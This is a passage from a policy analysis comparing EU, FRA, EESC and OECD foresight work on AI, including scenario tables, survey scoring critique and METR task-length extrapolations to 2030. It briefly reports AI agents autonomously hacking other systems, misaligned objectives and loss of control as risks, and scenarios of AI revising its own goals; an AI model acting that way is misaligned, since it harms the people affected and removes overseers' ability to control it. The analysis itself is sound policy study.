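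By late October, Clayton had introduced sweeping changes to undo the work of his two predecessors, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). In November he was asking some dismissed employees to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), which cited NBC News. Neither report mentions the Strategic Futures Group, and there was no public sign of a successor to Global Trends by early December 2026. The most recent edition predates the spread of large language models, so American officials have no current public, long-range study of AI and society from their own intelligence agencies.

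## European Union foresight reports and AI scenarios

The European Commission has published Strategic Foresight Reports since 2020. The latest, the *2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, subtitled "Resilience 2.0", came out on 9 September 2025 and looks ahead to 2040. AI is one of many subjects in it, alongside security, trade, climate change and ageing.

The Commission's report sets out a vision of a successful EU in 2040 but contains no scenarios. One reason may be that it is a formal communication to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national ministers meet, and proposes action in eight areas. If it also described a future in which the Commission's strategy fails, critics could reasonably ask why the Commission was still following that strategy. British officials, by contrast, can publish scenarios without committing ministers to anything. For AI scenarios, the Commission went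 to outside researchers, who produced them for a study of research and innovation.

### The Commission, its research centre and ESPAS

The European Commission says its Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport is politically responsible for foresight. The Secretariat-General, its central department, coordinates the work. The Joint Research Centre, its in-house scientific service, supplies the methods, and an internal network links all the departments. The Commission works with the EU's other institutions through the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), which leads a regular scan for early signs of change.

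The European Commission's *Strategic Foresight Reports* page describes substantial studies that the Joint Research Centre did for three of the earlier editions. For 2021, it wrote scenarios of the EU's global standing in 2040 and had experts rank the issues those scenarios raised. For 2022, it worked backwards from the EU's climate goals with more than 200 participants. For 2023, it developed four scenarios of a climate-neutral EU in 2050 and a path to each. The page lists no edition for 2024, and the 2025 edition had no such study.

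The Commission drew on its own recent strategies, and on the reports by Enrico Letta, Mario Draghi and Sauli Niinistö that had informed them, instead of conducting a study. It also issued a public call for evidence and consulted its departments, the EU's agencies, think tanks and member states. It cited the OECD's list of 25 possible disruptions as evidence that unlikely futures are plausible, but did not develop any of them. It called the report "transitional" because it was the Commission's first foresight report since taking office, and promised to use the full range of foresight methods from 2026.

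The Commission used a 2024 ESPAS report on global trends to 2040 as a source on slow change. It cited the report's projection that the EU will have 17 million fewer working-age people in 2040 than in 2023. As in *Global Trends 2040*, ageing is the slow change with solid numbers. The Commission also cited ESPAS on Africa's growing population and the widening differences between European regions. Its passages on AI relied on sources such as the World Health Organization and an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and did not cite the ESPAS report.

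The 2026 edition does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, a page on a Norwegian site that follows EU law, lists it as in preparation. The Commission invited evidence for it between 11 December 2025 and 22 January 2026. Its announcement says the report will cover the EU's long-term role in the world and analyse "key geopolitical dimensions", but does not mention AI. ESPAS appears to have a similar focus this year, because the European Committee of the Regions' *Europe 2040* page advertises an event on the future of European security. The next edition may therefore cover alliances more than work or family life.

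### Dependence on foreign companies and dependence on AI

In Resilience 2.0, the European Commission describes AI as a general-purpose technology that will affect every area of human activity. It expects AI to speed up science, disrupt jobs and perhaps raise productivity. It warns that AI gives many people abilities that only governments or experts used to have, including the means to build advanced biological weapons. It concludes that AI calls for "urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes", but does not begin that reflection in the report.

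The Commission notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control around 70 per cent of the EU's cloud infrastructure, the remote computers on which much AI runs. Digital services often become more useful as more people join them, which makes it hard for new competitors to break in. The Commission fears espionage, interrupted services and economic coercion. It also observes that a few global companies influence research agendas and public policy so strongly that the boundary between commercial and public actors is blurring.

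The report recommends that the EU develop frontier AI safely in Europe, with its own data centres and foundation models, the large general systems on which developers build products. It also recommends that the EU have a say in how such systems work and "what goals they optimise for". It contrasts this approach with the market-driven American model and the state-driven Chinese one, but says the EU's own model can hinder innovation and has funding problems.

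European ownership would reduce dependence on foreign companies, but not on AI itself. Suppose a national tax office replaces an American system with a French one. The US government can no longer threaten to cut off the service. But if the office has spent ten years without training anyone to assess complicated returns by hand, it still cannot work without the software. The French supplier can also raise its price because the office has few alternatives.

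The Commission treats dependence almost entirely as reliance on foreign suppliers. This concern is sensible and covers much of what GO-Science described in Transformation Economy, where British profits flow to American AI companies. But a government that measured its success by the share of its suppliers that are European could reach 100 per cent while its staff lost the ability to check the suppliers' work.

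The Commission wants to manage the risks of "misuse, malfunction or misalignment" in the most advanced models. Each involves a user or system doing something wrong, so the list leaves out the structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. The Commission does recognise such risks a few pages earlier, where it asks for safeguards against technology's effects on workers' rights, democracy, trust and social cohesion. But the shorter list appears in the section on what to do, so an official responsible for advanced AI might read only that list.

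### Too few workers or too few jobs

The European Commission predicts that ageing will leave the EU short of workers, which will strain public budgets and make it harder to raise enough money from taxes on labour. It also predicts that AI will cause "profound shifts" in the labour market and says the EU must prepare for them. The Commission doesn't say how these opposing trends will combine. That will depend on how much work AI takes over.

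Suppose that three in four of the missing 17 million people would have had jobs. The EU would then lose nearly 13 million workers by 2040. If AI automates 5 million jobs in the meantime and nothing else changes, the labour shortage shrinks to almost 8 million. If AI automates 25 million jobs, about 12 million workers are left without jobs. The number of people paying tax on wages falls by nearly 13 million in the first case and 25 million in the second. This calculation also leaves out differences in location and skills, which would keep a redundant accountant in Lyon from filling a care home vacancy in rural Bulgaria.

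The Commission's main remedy is retraining, through large-scale programmes, lifelong learning as a social norm, and schools that prepare children for several careers. This would work well in the first case, where there are jobs to train for. In the second, a department would at least want to know which occupations were still hiring and how long they were likely to continue. Two short scenarios based on these numbers would have made the problem clear.

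The Commission also supports shifting taxation from labour to activities that harm others, such as pollution, as long as revenue is maintained. This is reasonable as tax policy, because taxes on labour make hiring more expensive. But the Commission, like GO-Science, treats the shrinking wage base only as a budget problem and does not address the loss of leverage that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

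### Democracy and well-being

The Commission is blunter about democracy than GO-Science or the American agencies. It writes of "a new global oligarchy" in which a few technology billionaires increasingly influence politics. It reports that 42 per cent of young Europeans get their news mainly from TikTok, Instagram or YouTube. Algorithms on these platforms favour divisive posts and show each person a different selection, so citizens have fewer facts in common when they argue about policy. AI-generated fake news then makes them easier to manipulate.

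The Commission thinks that healthy democracies correct themselves because they are adaptable and hold leaders to account. It adds that they can erode without strong protection, and that restoring them is difficult even after voters elect a government that promises to do so. This view falls between those of Jedlička, who expects organised resistance, and Kulveit and colleagues, who expect the means of resistance to weaken. The Commission's evidence comes from countries whose leaders undermined the courts or the press, so it applies less directly to a country where nobody set out to weaken institutions.

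As a positive sign, the Commission cites a spring 2025 opinion survey in which 52 per cent of Europeans said they tend to trust the EU, the highest figure since 2007. Among those aged 15 to 24, the figure was 59 per cent. Trust is a useful indicator of how people feel about institutions, but a poor indicator of how much influence people have over those institutions.

One early sign in Resilience 2.0, taken from the ESPAS scan, concerns brain data. Wearable devices could record signals from a person's nervous system. Language models can already take emotions into account, and such data could make them much better at it. Algorithms can also predict which posts will spread most widely. Someone who combined all this might steer the political behaviour of individuals and whole societies. This is the closest the report comes to meeting the hardest of the four tests for such reports, because the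 AI works exactly as its operator wants and citizens lose influence. But, as in the surveillance states in *Global Trends 2040*, somebody takes that influence on purpose.

The Commission writes that education, work, health and the quality of life matter in themselves, and it lists people's well-being as one of three things a resilient EU must deliver by 2040. It reports rising loneliness and an extreme increase in mental health problems among young people, which it blames partly on social media. It does not mention AI companions, which GO-Science included in two of its five scenarios nine months later.

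Resilience 2.0 thus treats social change as a concern in its own right, but rarely examines AI as a cause. It also treats jobs and democracy separately, with jobs under two of its eight areas of action and democracy under another. The Commission does not consider whether people who lose their place in the economy also lose political influence. It comes closest when it describes a "geography of discontent", in which regions that miss out on growth turn against the system, and adds that new technology may complicate this.

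The report describes a vision of 2040, in which Europeans "confidently use safe technologies" and enjoy rewarding work, and lists things to do now, but it doesn't describe how change would unfold between the two either. For the 2022 edition, the Joint Research Centre had worked backwards from a goal. The same method could have produced dates here, such as the year by which schools would need new curricula if pupils who start in 2028 are to enter a changed labour market in 2040.

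### The research and innovation scenarios

The Commission's other source on AI futures is a study of what AI means for European research and innovation. The German institute Fraunhofer ISI ran the scenario work, and its project page, *The Futures of AI*, lists the Commission as the client and four other research and consulting organisations as partners. The team studied AI trends, mapped how far each sector of the economy uses AI, developed scenarios and drew policy recommendations from them. Fraunhofer ISI dates the project to January to March 2025, so parts of the scenario work may be more than a year older than the final report of May 2026.

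Commission officials and outside experts wrote five scenarios for 2040 in what the institute calls a scenario sprint. Kerstin Cuhls, who organised the process, described the results to a colleague (Beckert and Cuhls, *What can Europe's AI-future look like?*).

| Scenario | What sets it in motion | The EU in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe Leads a unique AI Revolution | Public funding for alternatives to generative AI | Ahead of the United States and China |
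| The EU Safety First Payoff in the Long Run | A serious AI accident | Successful with trusted AI for particular fields |
| A rearmed EU among the frontrunners in the global AI race | Military spending | In the leading group |
| EU attached to Transnational Global AGI and ASI Networks | AI that matches or far exceeds human intelligence | A user of systems that large companies own |
| The Global AI Winter | Generative AI stays unreliable and investors lose faith | Starting research again after a stock market crash |

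As the right-hand column shows, the scenarios differ mainly in how well Europe competes, and in three of them it catches up or takes the lead. People appear as a means of competing. They train for new jobs in the rearmed EU, and in the safety scenario their alarm after the accident creates demand for trustworthy products. In the interview, Cuhls does not discuss what happens to schools, marriages or trade unions in a Europe that leads the AI revolution.

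The safety scenario has a good account of how one change leads to another. An accident frightens the public, who demand safety from developers and users. Large investments in security follow, and AI then gains acceptance in one field after another. Jedlička asked for this kind of corrective feedback, and few scenarios have it. But the feedback starts only after an accident, just as the most ambitious reforms in *Global Trends 2040* came only after a disaster.

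In the scenario about global networks, AI makes some decisions itself, and large companies own it and take the profits. The EU builds attractive services on top of it, especially in education. According to Beckert and Cuhls, leadership no longer matters in this scenario, because where AI comes from makes no difference once it operates independently.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Resilience 2.0, which treats foreign ownership of cloud computing as a danger even at today's level of AI. An education ministry that rented its teaching from such a network would still want to know who could change the lessons and whether it could leave. The ministry has lost control either to the AI, if it really decides for itself, or to the owners, if they still decide. The scenario accepts either loss in exchange for good services. Nothing in the interview suggests that this future requires a malfunction,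 so the scenario meets the hardest of the four tests better than anything in Resilience 2.0. A ministry could use the scenario to test a policy, but the ministry would have to work out the loss of influence for itself.

The AI Winter scenario has aged worst. It depends on developers failing to stop generative AI from inventing facts, so that businesses cannot use it for critical work. A financial crash remains possible, but after the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 it is hard to imagine researchers having to start again from nothing. Cuhls also said in the interview that people have to decide at the crucial points in research. That may be good policy, but the autumn's results make it less convincing as a description of what AI can do.

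### Uneven adoption and three priorities

The sprint produced five scenarios, but the study's final report has three. *The futures of artificial intelligence* (Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) uses these three to discuss deep uncertainties about the path of AI development. They find that European organisations adopt AI unevenly, and attribute this to fragmented markets, limited access to data, skills shortages and investment gaps.

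These four obstacles can reinforce one another. Suppose a small firm in Estonia makes AI software that reads hospital scans. It needs scans from several countries to train the system, but each country has its own rules for releasing them. It then has to persuade 27 health systems, one at a time, to use the software, so investors expect slow growth and offer little money. With so little money, the firm cannot match the salaries American companies pay engineers.

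All four are reasons organisations that want AI struggle to get it. A hospital might also hold back because its patients or nurses do not want it, as some do in GO-Science's Slow Burn. The difference is large for a team studying gradual change, because better access to data would remove the first kind of delay, while the second may be a society deciding how much to hand over to AI. It may seem small to a team advising on innovation policy, because adoption is low either way.

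Uneven adoption could also serve as an early warning. If banks in one member state automate five years ahead of banks in another, officials in the second country can see what happens to trainees, wages and errors in the first before they decide anything. No other body covered so far has 27 countries with common statistics to compare. The EU would lose this advantage if it treated every difference between member states as a gap to close as fast as possible.

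Mehnert and colleagues set three priorities: acting under uncertainty, becoming more competitive through adoption, and shaping a distinct European path for AI. The first is the standard argument for foresight. The second makes wider use of AI a goal in itself, so a ministry following it would track how many firms use AI but would need another reason to track how many people can still do the work without it. The third leaves more room for social aims. It would be a policy on gradual change if a distinct path means that citizens keep a say in how schools and courts use AI, but an industrial policy if it means European suppliers.

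The study is about research and innovation, so its focus on competitiveness is reasonable. It would be a problem if officials treated the study as the EU's general account of life with AI.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) started with people's rights instead. *Exploring futures of fundamental rights in the European Union* criticises EU foresight for not yet taking fundamental rights into account systematically. FRA brought together 35 experts and produced five scenarios for 2040. It then described the futures it would like to see, worked out paths to them, and tested policy options against possible disruptions. This is a fuller process than the Commission used for Resilience 2.0.

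Even so, the agency's two axes are the strength of the EU and the state of relations between world powers. An official can use them to ask what happens to privacy in a weak EU surrounded by hostile powers, but not to compare two futures that differ only in how many decisions courts and welfare offices hand to AI. In all three European exercises, Europe's place in the world is the main thing at stake or the main variable, and the exercises treat changes in labour, trust and the delegation of decisions as consequences of it.

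### The Committee's objections

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of organised civil society, adopted *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), its opinion on Resilience 2.0, on 18 March 2026 by 184 votes to none, with three abstentions. The Committee welcomes Resilience 2.0 but finds it "too close to existing political trajectories". The Committee wants the Commission to present several contrasting futures, such as an optimistic, a pessimistic and a highly disruptive one, and to test its proposals against each.

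The Committee also asked how Commission officials identified and challenged their core assumptions, which tools they used to study how trends interact, and how they tested the policy options. These are fair requests. GO-Science published its critical uncertainties and scores, so outsiders can dispute them, whereas the Commission listed whom it had consulted but did not show what difference any of them made.

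The Committee's main substantive criticism is that the Commission relied on megatrends, which extend existing developments in a straight line, and so missed sudden breaks. It suggests testing policies against unlikely disruptions with severe effects, including the emergence of a "tech titan". This would improve the report but do little to address gradual change. A team that read the opinion literally would add a crisis to each scenario and still overlook a slow handover of decisions, which is not an unlikely shock and may not proceed steadily either, since it may speed up as competitors follow one another.

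The EESC's less prominent request for a separate foresight exercise on the EU's own administration would help more. The exercise would include a test of whether the administration can absorb AI in "regulatory and executive functions". It could also examine how many officials must still be able to assess a merger or a medicine without AI, and how the Commission would notice if the number fell too low. The Committee also calls for common measures of social and institutional resilience across the EU, but warns against making them so strict that they add to paperwork.

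The Commission does not have to follow any of this, because the Committee only advises. The opinion also came late. The Commission referred the report to the Committee in January 2026, four months after publishing it, and the Committee adopted its opinion eight weeks after the call for evidence on the next edition had closed.

### Influence on policy

The European Commission's Better Regulation toolbox, its guidance for officials who prepare laws, has a section on using foresight to design policies that survive long-term change, as the FRA notes. The toolbox explains how to use foresight, but it does not show that officials did so when drafting any particular law. The rules may also have changed. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November 2026, refers to a "revamped" better regulation framework for new proposals.

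Many recommendations in Resilience 2.0 match what the EU is doing, but most are poor evidence of the report's influence because the policy came first. The report cites the Commission's AI Gigafactories, a plan for very large computing centres, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI as promising examples, so both already existed. It recommends a framework on fairness between generations, a subject that was already in a commissioner's title. It also presents its whole approach as closely linked to the Preparedness Union Strategy, an earlier document.

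The same caution applies to the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan for spreading AI through industry and public services. The Commission published it in October 2025, a month after Resilience 2.0, but had announced it in April. Even if the strategy cited the foresight report directly, that would be weak evidence of influence, because officials often cite recent documents to show that their proposals are consistent with them. As with Global Trends, a draft that changed after testing would be better evidence. For example, the Commission might plan to subsidise AI in hospitals, find that the plan would leave hospitals unable to function during an outage, and add a requirement to keep some staff in practice at working without AI.

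Restating a policy in a foresight report can still help departments see how their plans fit together, and it gives people outside the Commission a text they can use to hold the Commission to account. But a foresight team that starts from current strategies is unlikely to find the gradual changes that those strategies would make worse.

Incidents get into official documents more easily than slow change does. The Commission lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the year's troubles in the opening paragraph of its 2027 work programme, along with drought, energy prices and Russian attacks.

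One recommendation in Resilience 2.0 could make slow change easier to see, and outsiders could check whether the Commission follows it. The Commission has developed a dashboard of indicators for sustainable and inclusive well-being, which it considers ready for use in evaluating policies and deciding on investment and reform. If it added a few measures of how people live and work with AI, such as how many trainees firms take on in heavily automated professions, it could track them every year in all 27 countries. A researcher could then check whether a proposal for AI in public services had considered those figures and changed as a result.

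## The OECD's survey of AI futures and its capability scenarios

In 2023 the OECD asked a group of experts to score a long list of possible AI risks, benefits and policies, which led to a report on priorities in November 2024. In February 2026 it published four scenarios of what AI systems might be able to do by 2030. The survey covered many effects on society but put no dates on them, and the scenarios are almost entirely about the technology.

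### A survey of 131 possible developments

The OECD set up its Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023, arguing that policy discussions often covered existing problems while the long-term implications of AI remained largely unknown (OECD, 2023). Three people chair the group: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, an official at the German Federal Chancellery. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023), the group would first take stock of possible risks, benefits and policies and choose the most important. It would then write scenarios around them, look for gaps in governance and make recommendations.

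OECD staff drew up the list from research and earlier discussions, and group members commented on a draft. The final version had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. The survey began in August 2023 and went only to group members. The group had grown to just over 65 members by June 2024, so the results reflect the opinions of a few dozen people.

The OECD asked members to give each item two scores from 0 to 10. "Importance" meant how important it was for governments to focus on the item, given the potential size and likelihood of its effects. "Actionability" meant how much difference a group of like-minded countries could make, ideally over the next 10 to 20 years, if they had the political will.

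The importance score doesn't separate likely, moderate harms from unlikely, enormous ones, a distinction that matters for slow change. For example, an expert might think office workers are very likely to lose some of their skills, causing moderate harm, and that someone is very unlikely to use AI to design a plague, which would cause enormous harm. The expert could reasonably give both risks a 6, but a minister would need quite different plans for them.

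It is harmless to assume political will for a subject like cyber defence, which few voters or companies oppose, but assuming it for the concentration of power ignores much of the problem. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people lose political will in the process, among other things, which makes such a risk less actionable than its score suggests.

The OECD sorted the items into four quadrants by importance and ease of action. Important items that were easy to act on were "policy opportunities", and important items that were hard to act on needed "heightened attention". Less important items that were easy to act on were "nice to haves". The OECD first called the remaining quadrant "not worth it", then renamed it "not high priority".

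Staff then sketched some desirable and undesirable futures, drawing on items in the top fifth for importance and the upper half of the scale for actionability. These criteria would have excluded a problem that experts considered grave but almost insoluble. The undesirable futures included the concentration of power and the prospect that AI's benefits "accrue to a select few". Others involved malicious use, a race to the bottom on safety, and a lack of rules and technical tools.

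The OECD also calculated how much the experts disagreed about each item. If five experts rate a risk 9 and five rate it 1, the average is 5, the same as if all ten had rated it 5, but the variance is 16 instead of 0. Loss of control divided the experts in a similar way. The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of its Digital Economy Outlook, reported that respondents had rated it as both one of the most and one of the least important risks. Yet they ranked the lack of reliable methods for aligning AI with human values among the most important. Some of them evidently wanted better methods even though they didn't expect a catastrophe without them.

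When the OECD presented early results in September 2023, the experts noted that the survey asked much more about AI's impact than about its speed, even though people would be better able to respond to gradual change. Some thought respondents had favoured risks they already knew, and gave AI safety as an example. Such a bias would make respondents less likely to choose slow and unfamiliar changes. Others wanted the OECD to consider, much as Jedlička does, that people and institutions learn and adapt.

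One expert objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because AI becomes embedded in society and people may not notice the harm. Others replied that radiation is invisible too. But people can measure radiation with a cheap instrument, and no similar instrument measures the influence citizens lose when an office hands its decisions to software.

### The ten priority risks

The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* came out on 14 November 2024. By then the list had shrunk slightly to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, and the report identified ten priorities of each kind. The table uses the order and examples from the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, an article summarising the report. The last column roughly classifies how each risk would usually arrive and does not come from the OECD.

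| Priority risk | Example of the harm | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated cyber threats | An attack on an energy grid | Event |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Trust in media and democratic institutions erodes | Slow change |
| Competitive races | Developers test their systems too little | Slow change |
| Misaligned objectives | A hiring system repeats past discrimination | Either |
| Excessive concentration of power | Countries depend on a few companies | Slow change |
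| Incidents in critical systems | Financial markets collapse | Event |
| Invasive surveillance | Governments censor people online in real time | Slow change |
| Governments unable to keep up | Rules leave safety problems unaddressed | Slow change |
| Opacity and lack of accountability | People cannot identify or correct harmful decisions | Slow change |
| Greater inequality | The gap between rich and poor widens | Slow change |

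On this reading, seven of the ten risks build up gradually. Gradual changes fit less easily in a risk register, but the OECD's experts only had to judge how important each subject was, so their list could include inequality as well as cyberattacks. The OECD does not describe the numbering as a ranking, so inequality's position at number ten does not mean the experts considered it the least important.

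The OECD takes the concentration of power seriously. A few companies in a few countries control the computing power needed for advanced AI, which makes others dependent on them. The OECD reports that some experts think such companies could turn market control into political power, and perhaps even bring about authoritarian rule. The European Commission's foresight report barely attempts to link economic and political change in this way. In the OECD's account, though, somebody takes the power and uses it, and none of the ten risks covers a loss of influence that nobody intends.

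The OECD's survey has a separate entry on lagging institutions, but it mainly covers regulations that fail to keep pace. An agency might update its rules every year and still lose the staff who could tell whether a company was following them.

The OECD has no separate entry for loss of trust, which it mentions as a result of cyberattacks, disinformation and accidents. Preventing those might not be enough to protect trust, because the disappointment with governments that *Global Trends 2040* described could lower it even without them. Loss of control has no entry either, although under misaligned objectives the OECD warns of possible catastrophic consequences as AI becomes more autonomous.

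Labour displacement is also missing from the list of risks, although the group's founding note had named it as a potential risk. Better job quality is one of the ten benefits. The OECD covers displacement under policy actions, where it says governments should retrain workers for disruption. The article adds that policymakers could use more work on long-term scenarios in which AI displaces labour and so changes wages and employment.

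A newer survey suggests that expert lists of AI risks are still changing. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on which risks matter most, who is most vulnerable to them and who should deal with them. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The paper lists overreliance on AI as an emerging risk, but none of the OECD's ten headings names it.

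In 2023, the OECD's experts agreed most on liability for harm, a requirement for AI to disclose that it is AI, research on evaluating systems, bans on certain uses, and controls on training and releasing high-risk models. These solutions concern AI systems and the people who build or use them, and none would change who owns AI or how a government raises its revenue. The ten policy priorities of 2024 are broader and include supporting civil society and using competition policy and stronger regulators to prevent excessive concentration of power.

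### Why a list of risks is not enough

Many of the ten risks make others worse. Suppose a national regulator employs 20 AI specialists, and a dominant company hires half of them at three times the salary. The regulator then takes two years longer to investigate the company, which uses that time to buy its main competitor. With less competition, the company raises its prices, and small firms and poorer schools stop using the best systems. In this example, concentrated power slows the government, the slower government allows more concentration, and both increase inequality.

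The OECD does describe some of these links. It calls opacity a cross-cutting risk that can worsen many others, and it explains how competition leads to inadequate testing. But it gives each risk a separate paragraph, so a department that received only the one on inequality might pay for school computers when a larger budget for the regulator would have done more.

The list also lacks dates, and the risk that looks most urgent does not always have the earliest deadline. A government can improve its power grid's defences this year or next, and each improvement will still help. But it can block a takeover only before the companies merge, and breaking them up afterwards is much harder. If a few suppliers will dominate the market by 2028, the deadline for competition policy is 2028, even if the harm to voters does not appear until 2040.

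The OECD recognised this problem and tried to address it. According to its summary of the group's June 2024 meeting, the OECD was working with the forecasting company Hypermind to estimate the probability of various developments. It planned to compare AI experts with "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record who may know little about AI. This resembles what Horowitz and Tetlock had wanted from the National Intelligence Council. Officials would learn much more from dated estimates for slow changes, such as the market share of the three largest AI suppliers in 2028, than from a high score for importance.

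### The plan for two sets of scenarios

At the same meeting, members debated how much attention to give artificial general intelligence. One suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few AI capabilities advance dramatically and much else stays the same. Another wanted the group to study existing social gaps as well as the technology.

According to the OECD (2025), members continued the discussion in November 2024 and settled on two kinds of scenario. One would describe how AI capabilities might develop. The other could build on the first and describe the effects on particular areas of life, such as health care, children, education, the media and communication between people.

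One expert wanted the scenarios to include unusual social changes, and asked whether bots might one day carry much of the communication between people, as other digital tools do now. Another insisted that the group understand the technology first. The paper that followed in 2026 took the second approach.

### Four scenarios for AI in 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) is a working paper, so it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. It uses evidence available up to October 2025 and combines a review of research, expert interviews, trend extrapolation and foresight methods such as horizon scanning. The Expert Group reviewed the result.

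The four scenarios differ in how quickly AI improves and, as a result, in what people still have to do.

- Progress Stalls: AI in 2030 resembles AI in 2025. It does tasks that take people hours, but needs detailed instructions and checking. The historical comparison is the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960.
- Progress Slows: AI is a useful assistant for tasks that take people hours or days. People define the tasks and review important decisions. The comparison is the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s.
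- Progress Continues: AI does many professional tasks that would take a person about a month, provided they are digital. People set the general direction and limits. The comparison is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the power of computer chips.
- Progress Accelerates: AI matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks and can revise its own broad goals. The comparison is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster.

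Hobbs and colleagues describe each scenario with nine indicators that the OECD published in 2025. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. They include "metacognition", which covers how well an AI system checks its own reasoning and identifies gaps in its knowledge, and "robotic intelligence", which is the ability to act independently in a natural environment.

| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
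|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

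The OECD assigns no probabilities to the scenarios because it considers the evidence too uncertain. The interviewed experts expected performance by 2030 that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, although all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Officials can therefore see which scenarios are central without being given a number that might look more precise than it is.

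The paper names nine interviewees: Álvaro Soto, Friedrik Heintz, Gopal Ramchurn, Hiroshi Ishiguro, Nick Jennings, Jonas Sandbrink, Stuart Russell, Susan Leavy and Yoshua Bengio. Eight work at universities in Europe, Asia and the Americas, and Sandbrink works at the UK's AI Security Institute. The authors chose them for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, which suits a paper about capabilities but means the interviews are not evidence about how hospitals or parliaments would respond to AI.

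### Eight uneven variants

The main scenarios assume that AI keeps roughly its present mix of strengths and weaknesses. Hobbs and colleagues also give each scenario two variants, most of which change that mix.

- In AI as a Narrow Tool, systems get better at problems such as coding and mathematics but cannot link tasks together.
- In Simple AI Agents, they monitor their own work better and can do simple computer tasks alone.
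- In Simple Robots, machines cope with clutter, bad light and changing surroundings.
- In Socially-Limited AI, systems write well but handle groups and long relationships badly.
- In Forgetful AI, they are creative and capable but learn little after their training.
- In Digital-Only AI, they do advanced work on computers but hardly any in the physical world.
- In Artificial General Intelligence, they reach human level on all nine indicators, including the physical ones.
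- In Superintelligence, they exceed human level on seven indicators and match it on the two physical ones.

The first two variants belong to Progress Stalls, the next two to Progress Slows, and so on. For studying society, these variants may be more useful than the main scenarios because they imply that different people would gain or lose. Suppose a city employs people in offices and care homes. With Digital-Only AI, the office jobs are at risk and the care jobs are much safer. With Simple Robots, a machine might carry meals and laundry around a care home, while office workers still define and check their software's work. Forgetful AI would favour employees who know the city's history, because the software could not easily learn it.

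The variants come close to the "mediocre futures" that a member of the group had asked for. GO-Science's British scenarios use a single scale for capability, so they show these differences less clearly.

### How the authors extrapolated the length of tasks

To make the scenarios concrete, Hobbs and colleagues applied METR's measure of task length, the time a human expert would need, to seven kinds of task. Software engineering has the best data, and task length there has doubled roughly every seven months. The time a car could drive itself without help doubled only about every 20 months.

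For software, the paper's table of starting values gives 137 minutes, but the accompanying text says that OpenAI's GPT-5 could do tasks of 217 minutes. The 217 is probably a miswriting of 2 hours and 17 minutes, which equals 137 minutes, and the projections fit the table's figure.

Progress Stalls assumes a plateau at double the starting value, or about four and a half hours. Progress Continues keeps the doubling time at seven months. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before. Progress Accelerates assumes the doubling time "will speed up by 10% for each doubling". If the first doubling takes 7 months, the next takes 6.3 and the third 5.67, so *n* doublings take 7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months in total.

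| Doublings | Task length | Months at a constant pace | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 hours | 14 | 13 |
| 4 | 37 hours | 28 | 24 |
| 6 | 146 hours | 42 | 33 |
| 8 | 585 hours | 56 | 40 |

Acceleration makes little difference at first. The gap is less than a month after two doublings, so an official watching the data could hardly tell which path AI was on, but it grows to 16 months after eight. In the Progress Slows scenario, eight doublings would take about 14 years.

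The formula also needs a limit, because as *n* grows the total approaches 70 months, so task length would become infinite less than six years after the start. The paper stops at one month, defined as 43,830 minutes, on the view that the measure stops being useful beyond that. It calls the 10 per cent figure relatively arbitrary. By its estimates, the capabilities in Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30 per cent faster than the last, in 2034 if each came 3 per cent faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

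Officials could easily misread the paper's days and months. Hobbs and colleagues project that AI in the Progress Continues scenario will complete 24-day software tasks by mid-2030. Eight doublings give 585 hours, which is 24 days only if each day has 24 hours. A person working 40 hours a week would need almost 15 weeks. The one-month limit is likewise about 18 working weeks. A department that took "24 days" to mean about a month of office work would expect AI to complete much smaller projects than the trend implies.

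### Whether AI could still stall at the level of 2025

The OECD's lowest scenario is already too low for cognitive work. By February 2026, when the OECD published its paper, AI had reached 12 hours on METR's measure, well over twice the plateau that scenario assumed. The rise from GPT-5's 137 minutes to 12 hours took about six months, but it would have taken 15 even under the Progress Accelerates scenario.

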